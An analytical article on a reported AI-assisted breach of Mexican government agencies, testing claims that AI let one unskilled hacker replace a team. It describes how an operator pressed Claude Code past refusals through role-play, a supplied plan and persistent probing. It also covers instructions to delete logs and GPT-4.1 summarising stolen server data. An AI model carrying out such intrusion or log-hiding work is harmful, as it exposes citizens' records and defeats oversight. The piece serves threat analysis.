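# "One hacker replaces a team": testing the claim against the 2025–26 breach of nine Mexican government agencies

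## What happened in the breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the networks of at least nine Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority, and copied huge numbers of records on taxpayers, births, marriages, vehicles and property. The attacker used two commercial AI systems. Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, is a programming agent that can write code and run commands on a computer. GPT-4.1 is a language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Press accounts often say "ChatGPT", but the attacker sent data to GPT-4.1 through a custom program. Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity startup, found traces of the attack and published them, and most of what the public knows about the breach comes from its work.

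Security firms and news sites soon cited the case as evidence that AI now lets one hacker, perhaps even an unskilled one, do what used to take a team of specialists. How well the case supports that claim depends on details the headlines left out, including the order of events and the size of the theft.

Some technical terms come up in every account. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access to or control of a machine. A remote command is an instruction that someone runs on a victim's computer from outside it. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Guardrails are the training and filters that AI companies use to make a model refuse harmful requests. The operator is whoever directed the attack, whether one person or several, and whatever their skill.

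### From November to mid-February

The operator began preparing in November 2025, weeks before touching a live target, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of Gambit's full technical report. By late December the operator had an organised project, prewritten prompts and a list of pre-approved commands. The operator therefore planned the campaign before starting it, even if they improvised parts of it later.

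The first intrusion activity dates from 27 December, when, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the operator ran a Claude Code session. The first target was the tax authority, the Servicio de Administración Tributaria (SAT). Claude refused at first and later complied, though it kept refusing some requests for the rest of the campaign. According to SOCRadar, the first commands ran on a live government server about forty minutes after the first refusal.

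Once inside SAT, the tax authority, the operator collected technical data from 305 internal servers and passed it to GPT-4.1, which turned it into reports on what each server held. SOCRadar also describes a service, built into SAT's own systems, that looked up taxpayers on demand in several government databases, and a second system that used the results to forge tax certificates. The certificates looked genuine because they contained real, current data.

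The attacker spread quickly to other government bodies. The security company Trend Micro had been tracking the same attacker under a different name and had found conversations between the operator and the AI on an exposed server. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* dates the compromise of six Mexican government entities to the nine days from 27 December to 4 January, but does not list them. If the six are among Gambit's nine, the operator entered most of the victims within the first week and a half, then spent most of the remaining six weeks moving deeper and taking data out. Trend Micro also describes a wider campaign in several Latin American countries, with targets that included governments and companies in finance, aviation and retail.

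The operator seems to have moved from one agency to the next in search of identity data. In Bloomberg's report of 25 February, carried by Claims Journal, Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said the operator kept asking Claude where else government identities might be stored. Simpson took this as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. According to Thomson Reuters, after the tax records the operator sought tax and national identity numbers and the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signature. Whoever holds such a key can sign official documents in another person's name, which is consistent with the forged certificates. In February, Gambit could not establish what, if anything, the operator had done with the stolen identities.

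In January, the operator also broke into Monterrey's water utility. Dragos, an industrial security company that helped Gambit with the utility, reports in *AI in the Breach* that the operator compromised the office network but failed to get into the systems that control equipment. The last activity was in mid-February. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. According to Dragos, Gambit recovered the material in late February, so the main activity had probably stopped before the bans.

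OpenAI's account differs from Gambit's on one point. OpenAI said that it too had banned the operator's accounts, and that its tools had refused the attempts to misuse them. But Gambit recovered thousands of reports on the breached servers that it attributes to GPT-4.1. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI meant only requests that were openly about hacking, since a request to summarise a server's configuration looks much like ordinary office work. OpenAI's short statement did not draw that distinction.

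### What the operator took

The table follows SOCRadar's summary of the technical report.

| Organisation | What the operator took or controlled |
|---|---|
| SAT, the federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records; 52 million directory records; login credentials for the whole domain; access to 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records; hundreds of judicial records; thousands of employee credentials |
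| State of Mexico (the state bordering the capital) | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property-owner records; millions of population-registry entries |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims; the system hosting the state's virtual servers, with 37 database servers; hidden software for keeping access, in 20 state agencies |
| INE, the national electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records; tens of millions more within reach, by estimate |
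| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 records of vendors' bids |
| Tamaulipas state government | Compromise of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages staff accounts and permissions; no record count |
| Mexico City health department | Compromise of an email server; no record count |

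The breach affected the nine agencies very unequally. The rows that give a number add up to roughly 490 million records, about 95 percent of them from SAT and the Mexico City civil registry. For two other bodies, the summary lists a compromised system but no stolen records. The AI systems also played a smaller part in some break-ins than in others. Gambit found that the operator got into several of the victims by manual methods, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

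The number of records is also a poor guide to the harm. Jalisco's 17,000 records of domestic violence victims are a very small share of the total, but an address in that file could put someone in physical danger, which a vehicle registration record usually would not.

Two of the nine agencies dispute that they were breached. The electoral institute told Bloomberg it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected. The tax authority and the other state governments did not immediately comment, and the national digital agency said only that cybersecurity was a priority. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but Bloomberg could not tell whether these were the same breaches.

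Jalisco's February denial looks weak because the April report described the state's server cluster in detail, including the number of machines (thirteen). An organisation can also fail to notice an intruder for months, so finding no sign of a breach is little evidence that none happened. The electoral institute's case is less clear because Gambit lists few records as taken. In both cases, the evidence against the denial comes from material the operator left behind, and its weight depends on how reliable that material is.

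### How the findings came out

Gambit's findings reached the public in two rounds, about six weeks apart, and much of the confusion over numbers comes from mixing them.

Gambit first released its findings through Bloomberg on Wednesday 25 February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* dates Gambit's own blog post to the day before. Gambit timed the release to coincide with its public launch, when it also announced $61 million in funding. VentureBeat then took the basic facts from Bloomberg and discussed them alongside other attacks, and smaller security sites had covered the story by early March. At that point Gambit had released a summary, some quotations and parts of the transcripts. If Dragos has the right date for the recovery of the material, Gambit's researchers had held it for days, not months.

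In the second round, Gambit published its full technical report on 10 April. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites it under the title *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*. The report is the source of the detailed victim list, the logs of prompts and commands, and the longer timeline. SOCRadar published its summary three days later. Dragos then published an analysis on the water utility, and Trend Micro published one on the wider campaign.

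Reports also differ on how long the attack lasted. Bloomberg wrote that it went on for "roughly a month" from December. The April report follows it to mid-February, about seven weeks after the first intrusion. Live Science's "two and a half months" fits only if the count begins at the very start of December, which is before the first intrusion but after the preparation in November.

### Why the totals disagree

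Bloomberg named eight victims: the tax authority, the electoral institute, four state governments, the Mexico City civil registry and the Monterrey water utility. A few days later, two reports that relied on Gambit gave higher totals. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten government agencies and a financial institution. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* counted at least ten government bodies, including the Mexico City health department. The April list adds the health department to Bloomberg's eight, making nine.

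The financial institution may have dropped out because the April report counts only government organisations; Trend Micro's mention of financial targets suggests that it was real. The missing tenth agency is harder to explain. Gambit may have withdrawn it on closer study or merged it with another. The total also depends on what counts as one organisation. The table lists Jalisco's government once, but the operator planted software in twenty of its agencies, and counting them separately would give a much larger number. "At least nine government organisations" is the safest wording, and it is close to SOCRadar's.

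A more serious misreading concerns the 195 million taxpayer records, which several headlines called "identities" and Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million* (2026) called "citizen records". Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, including children, so the number cannot be a count of living Mexican taxpayers. A tax register also lists companies, and it may well keep entries for people who have died or stopped paying, or hold more than one entry for the same person. The mismatch is larger for the civil registry, whose 220 million records would come to more than twenty for each of Mexico City's roughly nine million residents. Births, marriages and deaths over many generations would explain part of that, and perhaps data from other states or duplicate tables would explain the rest, but SOCRadar gives no breakdown. The number of people affected is therefore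 unknown, though it is surely in the tens of millions. Adding the rows of the table together would not give a better estimate, since the same person can appear as a taxpayer, a driver, a property owner and a spouse.

Sources also disagree on the number of civil records. SOCRadar and Hackread both give about 220 million, while Live Science, quoting the same report by Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, gives "295 civil records". The word "million" is probably missing, since every other entry in the list runs to millions, but 295 million would still be about a third higher than the other figure. The better approximation is 220 million, because two of the three accounts give it.

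The 150-gigabyte figure for the volume of data dates from February, when Bloomberg reported it alongside 195 million taxpayer records and an unspecified number of civil registry files. The 220 million figure appeared in coverage of the April report. Expert Insights repeated the 150 gigabytes in its article on that report, without saying whether Gambit had measured again. The volume is compatible with some 490 million records, since it allows about 300 bytes for each, enough for a name, an identity number and a short address in plain text, though not for scanned documents. But the 150 gigabytes should not be treated as a measurement of those 490 million records.

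The accounts also disagree on what happened to the records. SOCRadar writes that the operator exfiltrated the 195 million taxpayer records, meaning copied them out of the network, while Hackread writes "accessed" and Thomson Reuters "exposed". The difference matters because an operator with a working lookup service inside SAT could read any taxpayer's file without copying the whole register. The electoral institute is the only institution for which the April list, as SOCRadar gives it, distinguishes records taken from records the operator could reach. It lists 13,800 records taken, while the operator could probably have reached tens of millions.

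## What the claim says and who makes which version

Commentators drew different lessons from the breach, sometimes within a single article. Some concluded that AI now lets people without hacking skills carry out serious attacks. Others concluded that AI lets attackers do far more work, whatever their skill level. An attacker who does a great deal of work may already be skilled, so evidence about the amount of work is not necessarily evidence about skill.

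### Skill substitution and throughput gain

Skill substitution means AI supplies knowledge the operator lacks, so a less able person can do the task. For example, a tenant who reads no Portuguese can use a translation app to understand a rental contract in Lisbon. A throughput gain means AI lets people do more of the same work in the same time, whatever their skill. For example, a professional translator who corrects software drafts can finish ten contracts in the time she would have needed to translate three herself.

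The translator and the tenant may use the same software, and someone who saw only the finished translations might not be able to tell who had produced them. Without the software, though, the translator works more slowly, while the tenant cannot read the contract at all. If the software garbles the clause on the deposit, the translator will probably notice and the tenant probably won't.

Hacking has the same inference problem. The number of agencies breached or records copied measures output, which could be high because AI made a novice competent or because it made an expert faster. Telling these apart takes evidence of what the operator knew and what happened when the AI got something wrong.

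Both effects can also occur in one attack. An experienced intruder may write scripts faster with AI and also need it to explain an unfamiliar tax system. The word "team" is ambiguous too. A job can need several people because there is too much work for one person or because it requires more specialisms than one person has. AI can make up for a shortage of people by reading server files quickly, and for a shortage of specialists by supplying knowledge of databases, Windows networks and Linux servers. "One person did the work of a team" could mean either, and neither meaning implies that the person is unskilled.

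If AI substitutes for skill, defenders should expect more potential attackers, because people who could never have attacked a government before now can. If AI mainly raises throughput, they should expect largely the same attackers, each able to go after more victims.

### From the first reports to the technical report

The first press report, which Claims Journal carried on 25 February, described one "unknown Claude user" who had told the chatbot to act as an elite hacker. A beginner or an expert could have written that prompt.

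*How Hackers Used A Popular AI To Steal A Mountain Of Government*, published on 6 March by the consumer technology site SlashGear, makes a much stronger claim about skill. It says that attackers "no longer need to be technologically proficient" and that the attack "required relatively little technical knowledge". The article opens with "a hacker" but later refers to "a group of attackers", so its claim is about skill, not about one person replacing many.

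SlashGear's writer took the facts from VentureBeat's February report and concluded that the attackers had done little more than type Spanish-language prompts. The article appeared five weeks before Gambit's technical report, so the writer judged the operator's skill without most of the evidence about it. The writer also reports that Claude resisted until the attackers stopped role-playing and gave it a plan of action. That detail fits poorly with the conclusion, but the writer does not ask how the attackers got the plan.

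SlashGear also calls AI a "force multiplier" and compares the attacker to a chess player who cheats with a computer. These comparisons differ on how much skill the attacker needs. A force multiplier amplifies existing skill, so it does little for someone who has none. But a beginner who copies a chess program's moves will beat a master, because the program plays better than any human and its skill replaces the beginner's. Claude Code resembles the chess program only to the extent that the operator could follow its suggestions without choosing among them or correcting them.

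Gambit's own claim in April was narrower and concerned volume and pace. It used the phrase "a single operator" in the title of the post that presented its technical report. According to Expert Insights' paraphrase of the report, the operator worked at a pace that would typically require a team of human analysts. Lee (2026) likewise writes in *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, published in Singapore's Straits Times, that one operator processed a volume of data that "would normally require a team of analysts".

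The analysts in this comparison are people who read and sort what an intruder has collected. According to Barrientos in *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies*, GPT-4.1 generated 2,597 reports. If an analyst needed half an hour for each (a guess, and possibly a low one), the whole set would take one person seven or eight months of full-time work. That is a large throughput gain, and it would be as large for an expert operator as for a novice.

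SOCRadar made a similar claim on 13 April, saying that AI allowed one operator "to function with the output of a larger team". This claim is about output and leaves open how capable the operator was.

Other writers made stronger claims based on the same report. Barrientos, writing for the consumer site Gadget Review, says that AI compresses "nation-state-level cyberattacks from weeks to hours". The campaign took weeks, so "hours" can describe only particular steps. Live Science, citing Gambit's researchers, refers to "a small group of individuals", but the title of Gambit's report refers to a single operator. Only the material from the attacker's servers could settle this conflict.

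*Artificial intelligence helped amateur hackers break into government servers in Mexico*, an article on the Israeli popular-science site Hayadan, attributes the breach to an unskilled group. It describes the attackers as amateur activists, "five people at most", and says that in the past only states or large criminal organisations could have carried out such an attack. Its writer had read Gambit's technical report, so that report did not end the disagreement about skill. Part of the article's case is that the group lacked a deep understanding of the government's internal systems, but almost any outsider lacks that, including a very good hacker, so it does little to show that the group was unskilled at hacking.

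Hayadan also predicts a world full of "children, teenagers, and amateur hackers" with a lot of power. That prediction depends on skill substitution, because a pure throughput gain would give a child with no hacking ability very little.

Miranda (2026) was still making the strong version of the claim on 24 June. In *USMCA in the age of AI*, a Thomson Reuters article about the North American trade agreement, she wrote that "even a relatively unskilled hacker" can pull off massive government breaches like the one at Mexico's tax authority. One of her key points is that the attacker got into the federal tax portal in less than an hour. That speed is weak evidence of low skill, since a skilled attacker with the same tools should be at least as fast.

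### Check Point's changing wording

The security company Check Point published at least five texts on the breach between May and July 2026, some making stronger claims than others. All of them rely on Gambit's findings and add an interpretation of the breach, so Check Point's agreement with Gambit on the facts is not independent confirmation.

The most careful wording is in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026*, a review of recent attacks published on 26 May 2026. It lists three things AI has changed: speed, scale and breadth of knowledge. Its example of scale is "one operator reaching the operational footprint of an advanced team". A footprint is the extent of what an attack touches, such as the networks entered and the data taken, so this is mainly a claim about throughput. Under breadth of knowledge, the researchers write that expertise on demand "lowers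 the entry requirement" for sophisticated campaigns. That is a claim about skill substitution, but they make it about AI-assisted attacks in general and do not call the operator in Mexico unskilled.

Another passage in the digest, if anything, suggests the opposite. Check Point Research associates the "lower-skill end of AI adoption" with forum users who are still debating which model to use. "More advanced actors" combine commercial models with "custom automation pipelines that perform repetitive analysis at scale". The operator's custom program for GPT-4.1 closely resembled such a pipeline, and its results were used to direct new Claude sessions. Check Point Research does not explicitly place the operator among the advanced actors, and AI might have helped build the pipeline. Still, the operator does not fit the digest's description of the lower-skill end.

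Check Point's blog post on the digest, which Nimish (2026) republished on 25 May in *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, is less restrained. Check Point writes that AI automatically handled the mental work of "what would previously have required a skilled team". "Skilled" describes the people the work once needed and leaves open whether the operator could have been one of them. Check Point later writes that all the cases together show AI "lowering the skill threshold" for sophisticated attacks. That claim is much easier to defend for one of the cases, a phishing service sold ready-made to criminals, because the buyer doesn't have to build anything.

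Trade journalists then made a bigger claim than the digest's, that one person had a team's capabilities as well as its footprint. On 29 May, The Standard CIO's *Ataques con IA* (2026), a Spanish-language article for technology managers, reported that combining two AI systems had given one person capabilities that traditionally required a coordinated group of specialists. The article lists developers, analysts, network operators and experts in exploiting software flaws. One person can leave a team's footprint by repeating a few techniques against many machines, but to have a team's capabilities, that person must be able to do what each specialist does. The article also says that such attacks are now open to criminals with relatively limited resources, which could mean little money, few people or little knowledge.

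Check Point's strongest wording came in *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), the 13 July press release accompanying its annual report. In it, Lotem Finkelstein, a vice president at Check Point Research, says that AI is now running operations "that once required a skilled team" and that the "expertise barrier that separated capable attackers from the rest is disappearing". The first claim could be true because of throughput alone, but the second is about skill substitution and needs separate evidence. Because the Mexican breach is the release's leading example, readers will naturally apply both claims to it. The release then urges companies to "defend at machine speed" and describes Check Point's products for doing so, which gives the company a commercial reason to prefer the dramatic version.

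Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) is milder than the press release announcing it. Its introduction, which Finkelstein also signed, says the barrier "has been compressing steadily", not that it has disappeared. The case study on Mexico describes a single operator, the prompts and the commands, but makes no claim about how skilled the operator was and doesn't present the breach as an example of AI substituting for skill. In a passage on attackers' tools, the researchers write that AI makes a skilled attacker faster but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs". They do think that skill substitution happens, and give the example of a ransomware group whose relatively inexperienced developer probably used AI to produce work above their level.

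Check Point makes another claim, about who was in charge, in its blog post on the annual report. "The human set the architecture in motion," it writes. "The AI ran the operation." By the company's figures, 1,088 typed instructions led to 5,317 commands, or about one instruction for every five commands. That is a lot of automation, but "ran the operation" is a generous description of a system that a person instructed more than a thousand times. Heavy delegation also doesn't show that the operator was unskilled, since senior engineers delegate to juniors too.

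### The versions side by side

A dash means that the wording discussed above does not cover the point.

| Date (2026) | Source | Attackers | Operator's skill | What such an attack used to need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | SlashGear | "a group of attackers" | "relatively little technical knowledge" | Technical proficiency |
| 10 April | Gambit, as Expert Insights reports it | One | – | A team of analysts, to match the pace |
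| 13 April | SOCRadar | One | – | "a larger team", to match the output |
| After 10 April | Hayadan | "five people at most" | Amateur | A state or a large criminal organisation |
| 25 May | Check Point (blog) | One | No claim about this operator | "a skilled team" |
| 26 May | Check Point Research (digest) | One | No claim about this operator | "an advanced team", to match the footprint |
| 29 May | The Standard CIO | One | – | A coordinated group of specialists |
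| 24 June | Miranda | One | "relatively unskilled" | – |
| 13 July | Check Point (press release) | One | Expertise barrier "disappearing", in general | "a skilled team" |

The full claim, that AI let one unskilled person replace a team, combines parts of several accounts. SlashGear and Hayadan mention a lack of skill but write about groups. Gambit, SOCRadar and Check Point's digest mention a single operator and a team but do not call the operator unskilled. Miranda describes one unskilled hacker, and the July press release comes close to the whole claim by putting a remark about teams next to a remark about expertise. A reader of several accounts could easily come away with a stronger claim than most of them make.

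### The argument in premises

Written out as an argument, the strong claim is:

1. One person carried out the attack.
2. That person had little hacking skill.
3. AI did the specialist work.
4. Work of this kind used to need a team.

Therefore, AI let one unskilled person replace a team.

The conclusion is reasonable if all four premises are true, but two of them need careful reading. The premise that such work used to need a team has to hold for these nine agencies. Breaking into a well-defended government may take a team, but if some of the victims had left well-known flaws open for years, one competent person might have managed it before AI, in which case AI replaced less than the headlines suggest. The premise that AI did the specialist work depends on what counts as specialist. Writing an exploit clearly counts, and arguably so does deciding which of several hundred servers is worth attacking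 or noticing that a script has failed for an unexpected reason. If the operator kept making those judgments, AI did only part of the specialist work.

The premises also support different parts of the conclusion. If there were five attackers, the claim about one person is false, but Hayadan's comparison with states and large criminal organisations could still hold. If there was one experienced hacker, the conclusion only needs to drop the word "unskilled".

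A weaker argument drops the premise about skill: one person carried out the attack, AI did the specialist work, and such work used to need a team, so AI let one person, skilled or not, do a team's work. SOCRadar and the Check Point digest make roughly this argument. Anyone who accepts the strong argument must also accept the weaker one, but not vice versa. The most frequently cited figures, such as nine agencies, 5,317 commands and 2,597 reports, all measure output. They support the weaker argument but give almost no evidence of whether the operator was a beginner.

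Gambit's version is even narrower. It compares the operator's speed in working through collected data with that of a team of analysts, so it could be true even if the operator had done all the skilled intrusion work by hand.

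## Whether the record is sound and shows one person

Any count of the people behind the breach, like nearly everything else known about the operator, depends on the recovered record, meaning the prompts, logs, scripts and stolen files that researchers found on servers the attacker had used. It matters who found these files, who else has seen them and what they leave out.

### Where the files came from

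According to Claims Journal, Gambit's researchers were trying new ways to observe what hackers were doing online when they came across publicly accessible evidence of several active or recent attacks. One set of files contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The attacker had left these files exposed, so other companies could find them too.

At least two companies obtained copies of the conversations. Trend Micro found its copy on a command-and-control server, a machine from which an attacker directs compromised computers. It noticed that a press report matched what it had, and later compared technical traces, such as server addresses, with those in a fuller report, presumably Gambit's. They matched, so Trend Micro concluded that both companies were describing the same attacker.

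The other company, Oasis Security, published *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) on 6 April, four days before Gambit's technical report. Oasis describes files from an attacker's server in the United States, at the address 165.22.184.26. They included Spanish-language conversations with Claude, and activity started on 27 December, as in Gambit's timeline. The server also held scan results, login keys and a script for copying large Oracle databases. One folder, "dump_sellos_sat", apparently held internal files from the tax authority (*sellos* are seals, and Mexican businesses use digital ones to sign invoices). A text file listed database passwords for a regional water and wastewater system, which fits the Monterrey utility. Other files concerned births, marriages and deaths.

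Oasis doesn't mention Gambit or explain how it found the server, so the two companies may have read the same files or different ones. If they read the same files, their agreement shows only that Gambit didn't make the files up. That is still useful, because people would naturally suspect a startup with a launch to publicise of inventing or embellishing. Oasis's estimate of 150 gigabytes of stolen data is a weaker check, since the press had been repeating that number for six weeks.

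Dragos examined more than 350 of the files that Gambit had recovered, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. That means it can't vouch for where the files came from, but it does provide a second expert reading of them. It also complains that public discussion of AI attacks on infrastructure has sometimes amplified "fear and hype", so it wasn't simply repeating Gambit's most dramatic conclusions.

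The whole collection is unlikely to have been planted. Someone would have had to fake weeks of conversations, hundreds of working scripts and a large amount of convincing personal data, and Anthropic's own investigation would have had nothing to find. Exaggeration inside genuine files is a more realistic worry. Oasis describes a file called "findings.txt" that summarises a successful attack on a database. If Claude wrote it, the summary could be wrong, because language models sometimes produce false reports of success. Oasis also shows extracts from stolen records, which are much better evidence of a theft than a written summary.

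The record is also incomplete, because it covers only what the attacker saved on the servers that researchers happened to find. Gambit told Cybersecurity Dive that the attacker got into several of the victims manually, so some of the work may have left little trace in the AI logs.

### What the AI companies and the Mexican agencies confirmed

Anthropic's statement is the best outside confirmation. The company could check Gambit's claims against its own account data, and it had no commercial reason to admit that its product had helped someone steal government data. Its representative told Bloomberg, in the story that Claims Journal carried, that the hacker had kept probing Claude until its guardrails failed. That confirms the misuse and how it happened, but not which agencies lost data or how much. OpenAI acknowledged only attempts to break its rules. Both companies banned multiple accounts,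 but one person can open several accounts and several people can share one. Neither company said how many people it thought were involved.

Some of the Mexican denials apparently rested on technical checks and a review of logs. *Claude Code Mexico Breach* (2026), a 6 March blog post by the security company Xcitium, reports that these found no illegal access, but it doesn't name the bodies that carried them out. Xcitium recommends treating the figures as "reported by researchers" until independent forensic evidence appears.

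That is sensible advice about the figures, but clean logs are weak evidence in this case that no breach happened. In a transcript that Gambit gave to Bloomberg, the operator's rules for Claude included deleting logs and command history. Claude objected that a legitimate tester has no need to hide, but the operator may well have found another way to delete the logs.

Oasis Security's analysis adds little to Gambit's on Jalisco and the electoral institute, the two bodies that deny a breach. The targets it lists include federal agencies, Mexico City, Michoacán, Tamaulipas, a civil registry and a public utility, but neither of those two. The list may be partial, but the case against the two denials still depends mostly on Gambit.

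Another part of the Mexican government took the matter more seriously. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, reported on 6 March that the Ministry of Anticorruption and Good Government had opened several investigations into whether outsiders had broken in or staff had misused their passwords. Opening investigations doesn't prove a breach, and these may also have covered other leaks that winter. But their stated purpose was to find out how information had got out, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing was taken.

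Almost everyone who has analysed the files sells security products. The clearest sales argument is in Gambit Security's February post on the breach, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026). It argues that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible, so organisations should concentrate on being able to recover, the approach Gambit promotes. The recovered files can't establish such a general claim. Trend Micro, which sells prevention, found that strong security had stopped AI-assisted attackers in some cases.

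These interests are a good reason to discount superlatives and predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt the files, which several competing companies have examined. They also don't explain the phrase "single operator" very well. Gambit wrote about a group in its launch post, where it had the strongest incentive to dramatise, even though one hacker makes a better story than five.

### One operator or a small group

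Gambit Security attributed the attack to "a small group of individuals" in a February post and to "a single operator" in an April report. Live Science almost certainly took its mention of a small group from the February post, because the list of stolen records it attributes to the April report matches that post word for word, including the odd "295 civil records". The disagreement is therefore between Gambit's two accounts.

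The later wording deserves more weight because Gambit had spent six more weeks with the files. But it isn't clear that either phrase was a considered estimate. In February, Gambit's Curtis Simpson was talking to Bloomberg about "the human operator" while his company's post described a group. "A small group" may have been a loose way of saying "not a government", which was the post's point. "Single operator" could be loose too, since security analysts often write "the actor" or "the operator" without meaning that only one person was involved.

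Other companies that examined the attacker's files chose different words:

| Source | What it examined | How it describes the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gambit Security, February | Files from the attacker's infrastructure | "a small group of individuals" |
| Gambit, April | The same collection, after more study | "a single operator" |
| Oasis Security | One attacker server | "a single attacker" |
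| Trend Micro | An exposed command-and-control server | A Spanish-speaking "individual or group" |
| Dragos | More than 350 of Gambit's files | "an unknown adversary" |

Oasis gives no reason for its count. Trend Micro, which had the operator's conversations with Claude, did not commit to a number, and such files probably can't establish one.

A log of prompts records what someone typed, when, and in which session, but not who was at the keyboard. Regular gaps for sleep, the same spelling mistakes throughout, and a single line of thought from one session to the next would suggest one person. Signs of several people would include two sessions with different writing styles running at once, or weeks of typing around the clock.

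AI agents make some of these clues harder to interpret. An agent can keep working while its user sleeps, and one person can run several agents at once, so activity at all hours no longer implies that people worked in shifts. Trend Micro found that the operator kept a folder for each victim and had the AI write notes there on what it had done and learned, so a new session could pick up the unfinished work. These notes don't settle whether the operator worked alone, because they would be as useful to a colleague taking over for the night as to one person using an AI that doesn't retain earlier sessions.

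The number of prompts is consistent with a lone operator. The 1,088 typed instructions average about 22 a day over the seven weeks of the attack. Even if the operator had typed all of them in the nine days in which Trend Micro saw six agencies compromised, the rate would have been about 120 a day, which is busy but possible for one person. Three people typing occasionally could also have produced that many, so the count is little evidence that the operator worked alone.

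For the claim to hold, the person at the keyboard must also have worked alone. The Claude logs would not show anyone who broke into an agency manually and passed on the access, sold the operator a password, or planned to sell the forged certificates. The Anticorruption ministry was considering whether an insider had helped. This is plausible, since Valverde notes that Mexico's social security institute blamed an internal user for a leak in September 2025 that affected nearly 20 million pensioners. But an insider probably doesn't explain the whole breach. The victims belonged to federal, state and local government, and Gambit found evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 specific vulnerabilities, which staff with valid passwords would mostly not have needed.

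So the simplest reading of the AI sessions is that one person was working with Claude, and nothing in the published evidence contradicts it. It is much less certain that this person had no other help.

### The server's later use

The server that Oasis analysed also appears in Unit 42's September 2026 study of later attacks, which it groups under the name CL-CRI-1131. These attacks affected a transport organisation as well as federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. In an April intrusion, the attackers had trouble collecting data. They repeatedly tried to copy the files in which Windows stores password information, then made snapshots of whole drives and copied files from those. They also worked through a series of numbered scripts, fixing problems as they went. Unit 42 took this trial and error as a sign that a language model was writing the scripts.

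The April attackers used a server at 62.171.185.97 to take data out. Unit 42 searched for security certificates connected with it. A certificate lets a website prove that it controls its domain name, and researchers can search public records of certificates. The search led to domain names beginning with "m-doxa". Some of the endings are Spanish words, such as *apodo* (nickname) and *vacunas* (vaccines), while others are the abbreviations of Mexico's vehicle registry and foreign ministry. Unit 42 thinks the names indicate the attackers' functions and targets. The names would also suit a service for looking people up, similar to the one the operator had built inside the tax authority, but that is a guess from a handful of labels.

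The earliest certificate dates from 27 February 2026 and was hosted on 165.22.184.26, Oasis's server. Certificates from 20 April and 19 June belong to another server, where the attackers also ran NextChat, an open-source program for talking to several AI models through one web page. Unit 42 mentions Gambit's report as an account of earlier activity using several models, and appears to regard the Mexican breach as connected to the later activity.

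The weak point is the date, because by 27 February the breach had been over for about two weeks and Bloomberg had published its story two days earlier. If the server was rented, as attackers' servers often are, the address could have passed to a new customer. But it would be quite a coincidence if that customer was also interested in Mexican government data and labelled things in Spanish. It is more likely that the operator, or someone with access to the operator's server, set up the new web name. If it was the operator, losing the Claude and OpenAI accounts didn't end the activity, because the infrastructure was still in use in June.

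A shared server still doesn't prove that the same people were involved. Unit 42's study also covers a campaign against Brazilian banks that shares relay servers (machines that pass traffic along and hide its origin) with CL-CRI-1131, the Mexican cluster, yet Unit 42 tracks the two separately. It refers to "attackers" and "operators" in the Mexican cluster but doesn't estimate how many there were or name anyone.

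### Operation Escaneo and the Mexican Mafia

In early 2026, researchers at the security company CloudSEK found an open directory on 62.171.185.97, the server that Unit 42 later linked to the April intrusion. CloudSEK calls the campaign Operation Escaneo (*escaneo* means "scan"), and Unit 42 treats it as the same activity as CL-CRI-1131. The files in the directory pointed to victims mainly in Mexico, with others in Ecuador and Portugal. They included more than 1.3 million personal records from a single transport provider, and records of 3,708 connections through a tunnelling tool over at least 13 days.

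CloudSEK describes the attacker as a "well-resourced, operationally disciplined group" with its own scanning system, called Kimera, and a stock of tested exploits. Unit 42 looked at what it considers the same activity and found "a fundamental lack of operational maturity", because the attackers had left their server open to the internet. Both descriptions are probably partly right, but CloudSEK itself found the toolkit in an open directory, which makes "disciplined" questionable.

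CloudSEK attributes the campaign, with medium confidence, to the Mexican Mafia, a hacking group also known by the alias of its most visible member, Pancho Villa. The group was active in 2024, and CloudSEK's list of its known or claimed attacks includes at least four aliases. One member disclosed at least three flaws in the tax authority's website, and another offered a database of the State of Mexico's web addresses for sale. The group also published about 2.1 million emails from Mexico City officials. These victims overlap with the nine agencies, but anyone seeking data on Mexicans would choose the tax authority and the capital.

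CloudSEK says nobody has attributed the breach that Gambit described to the Mexican Mafia, but it has "high confidence" that the attacker it studied is "following the same footsteps". That phrase could mean the same people or imitators.

The tools are weak evidence that CloudSEK's attacker and the operator in the Mexican breach are the same person. Both used Chisel, which builds hidden tunnels into a network, and Neo-reGeorg, which turns a compromised web server into a relay. But Trend Micro found the same two tools in the attacks on Brazilian financial organisations, which it considers a separate campaign and attributes to one or more Portuguese speakers.

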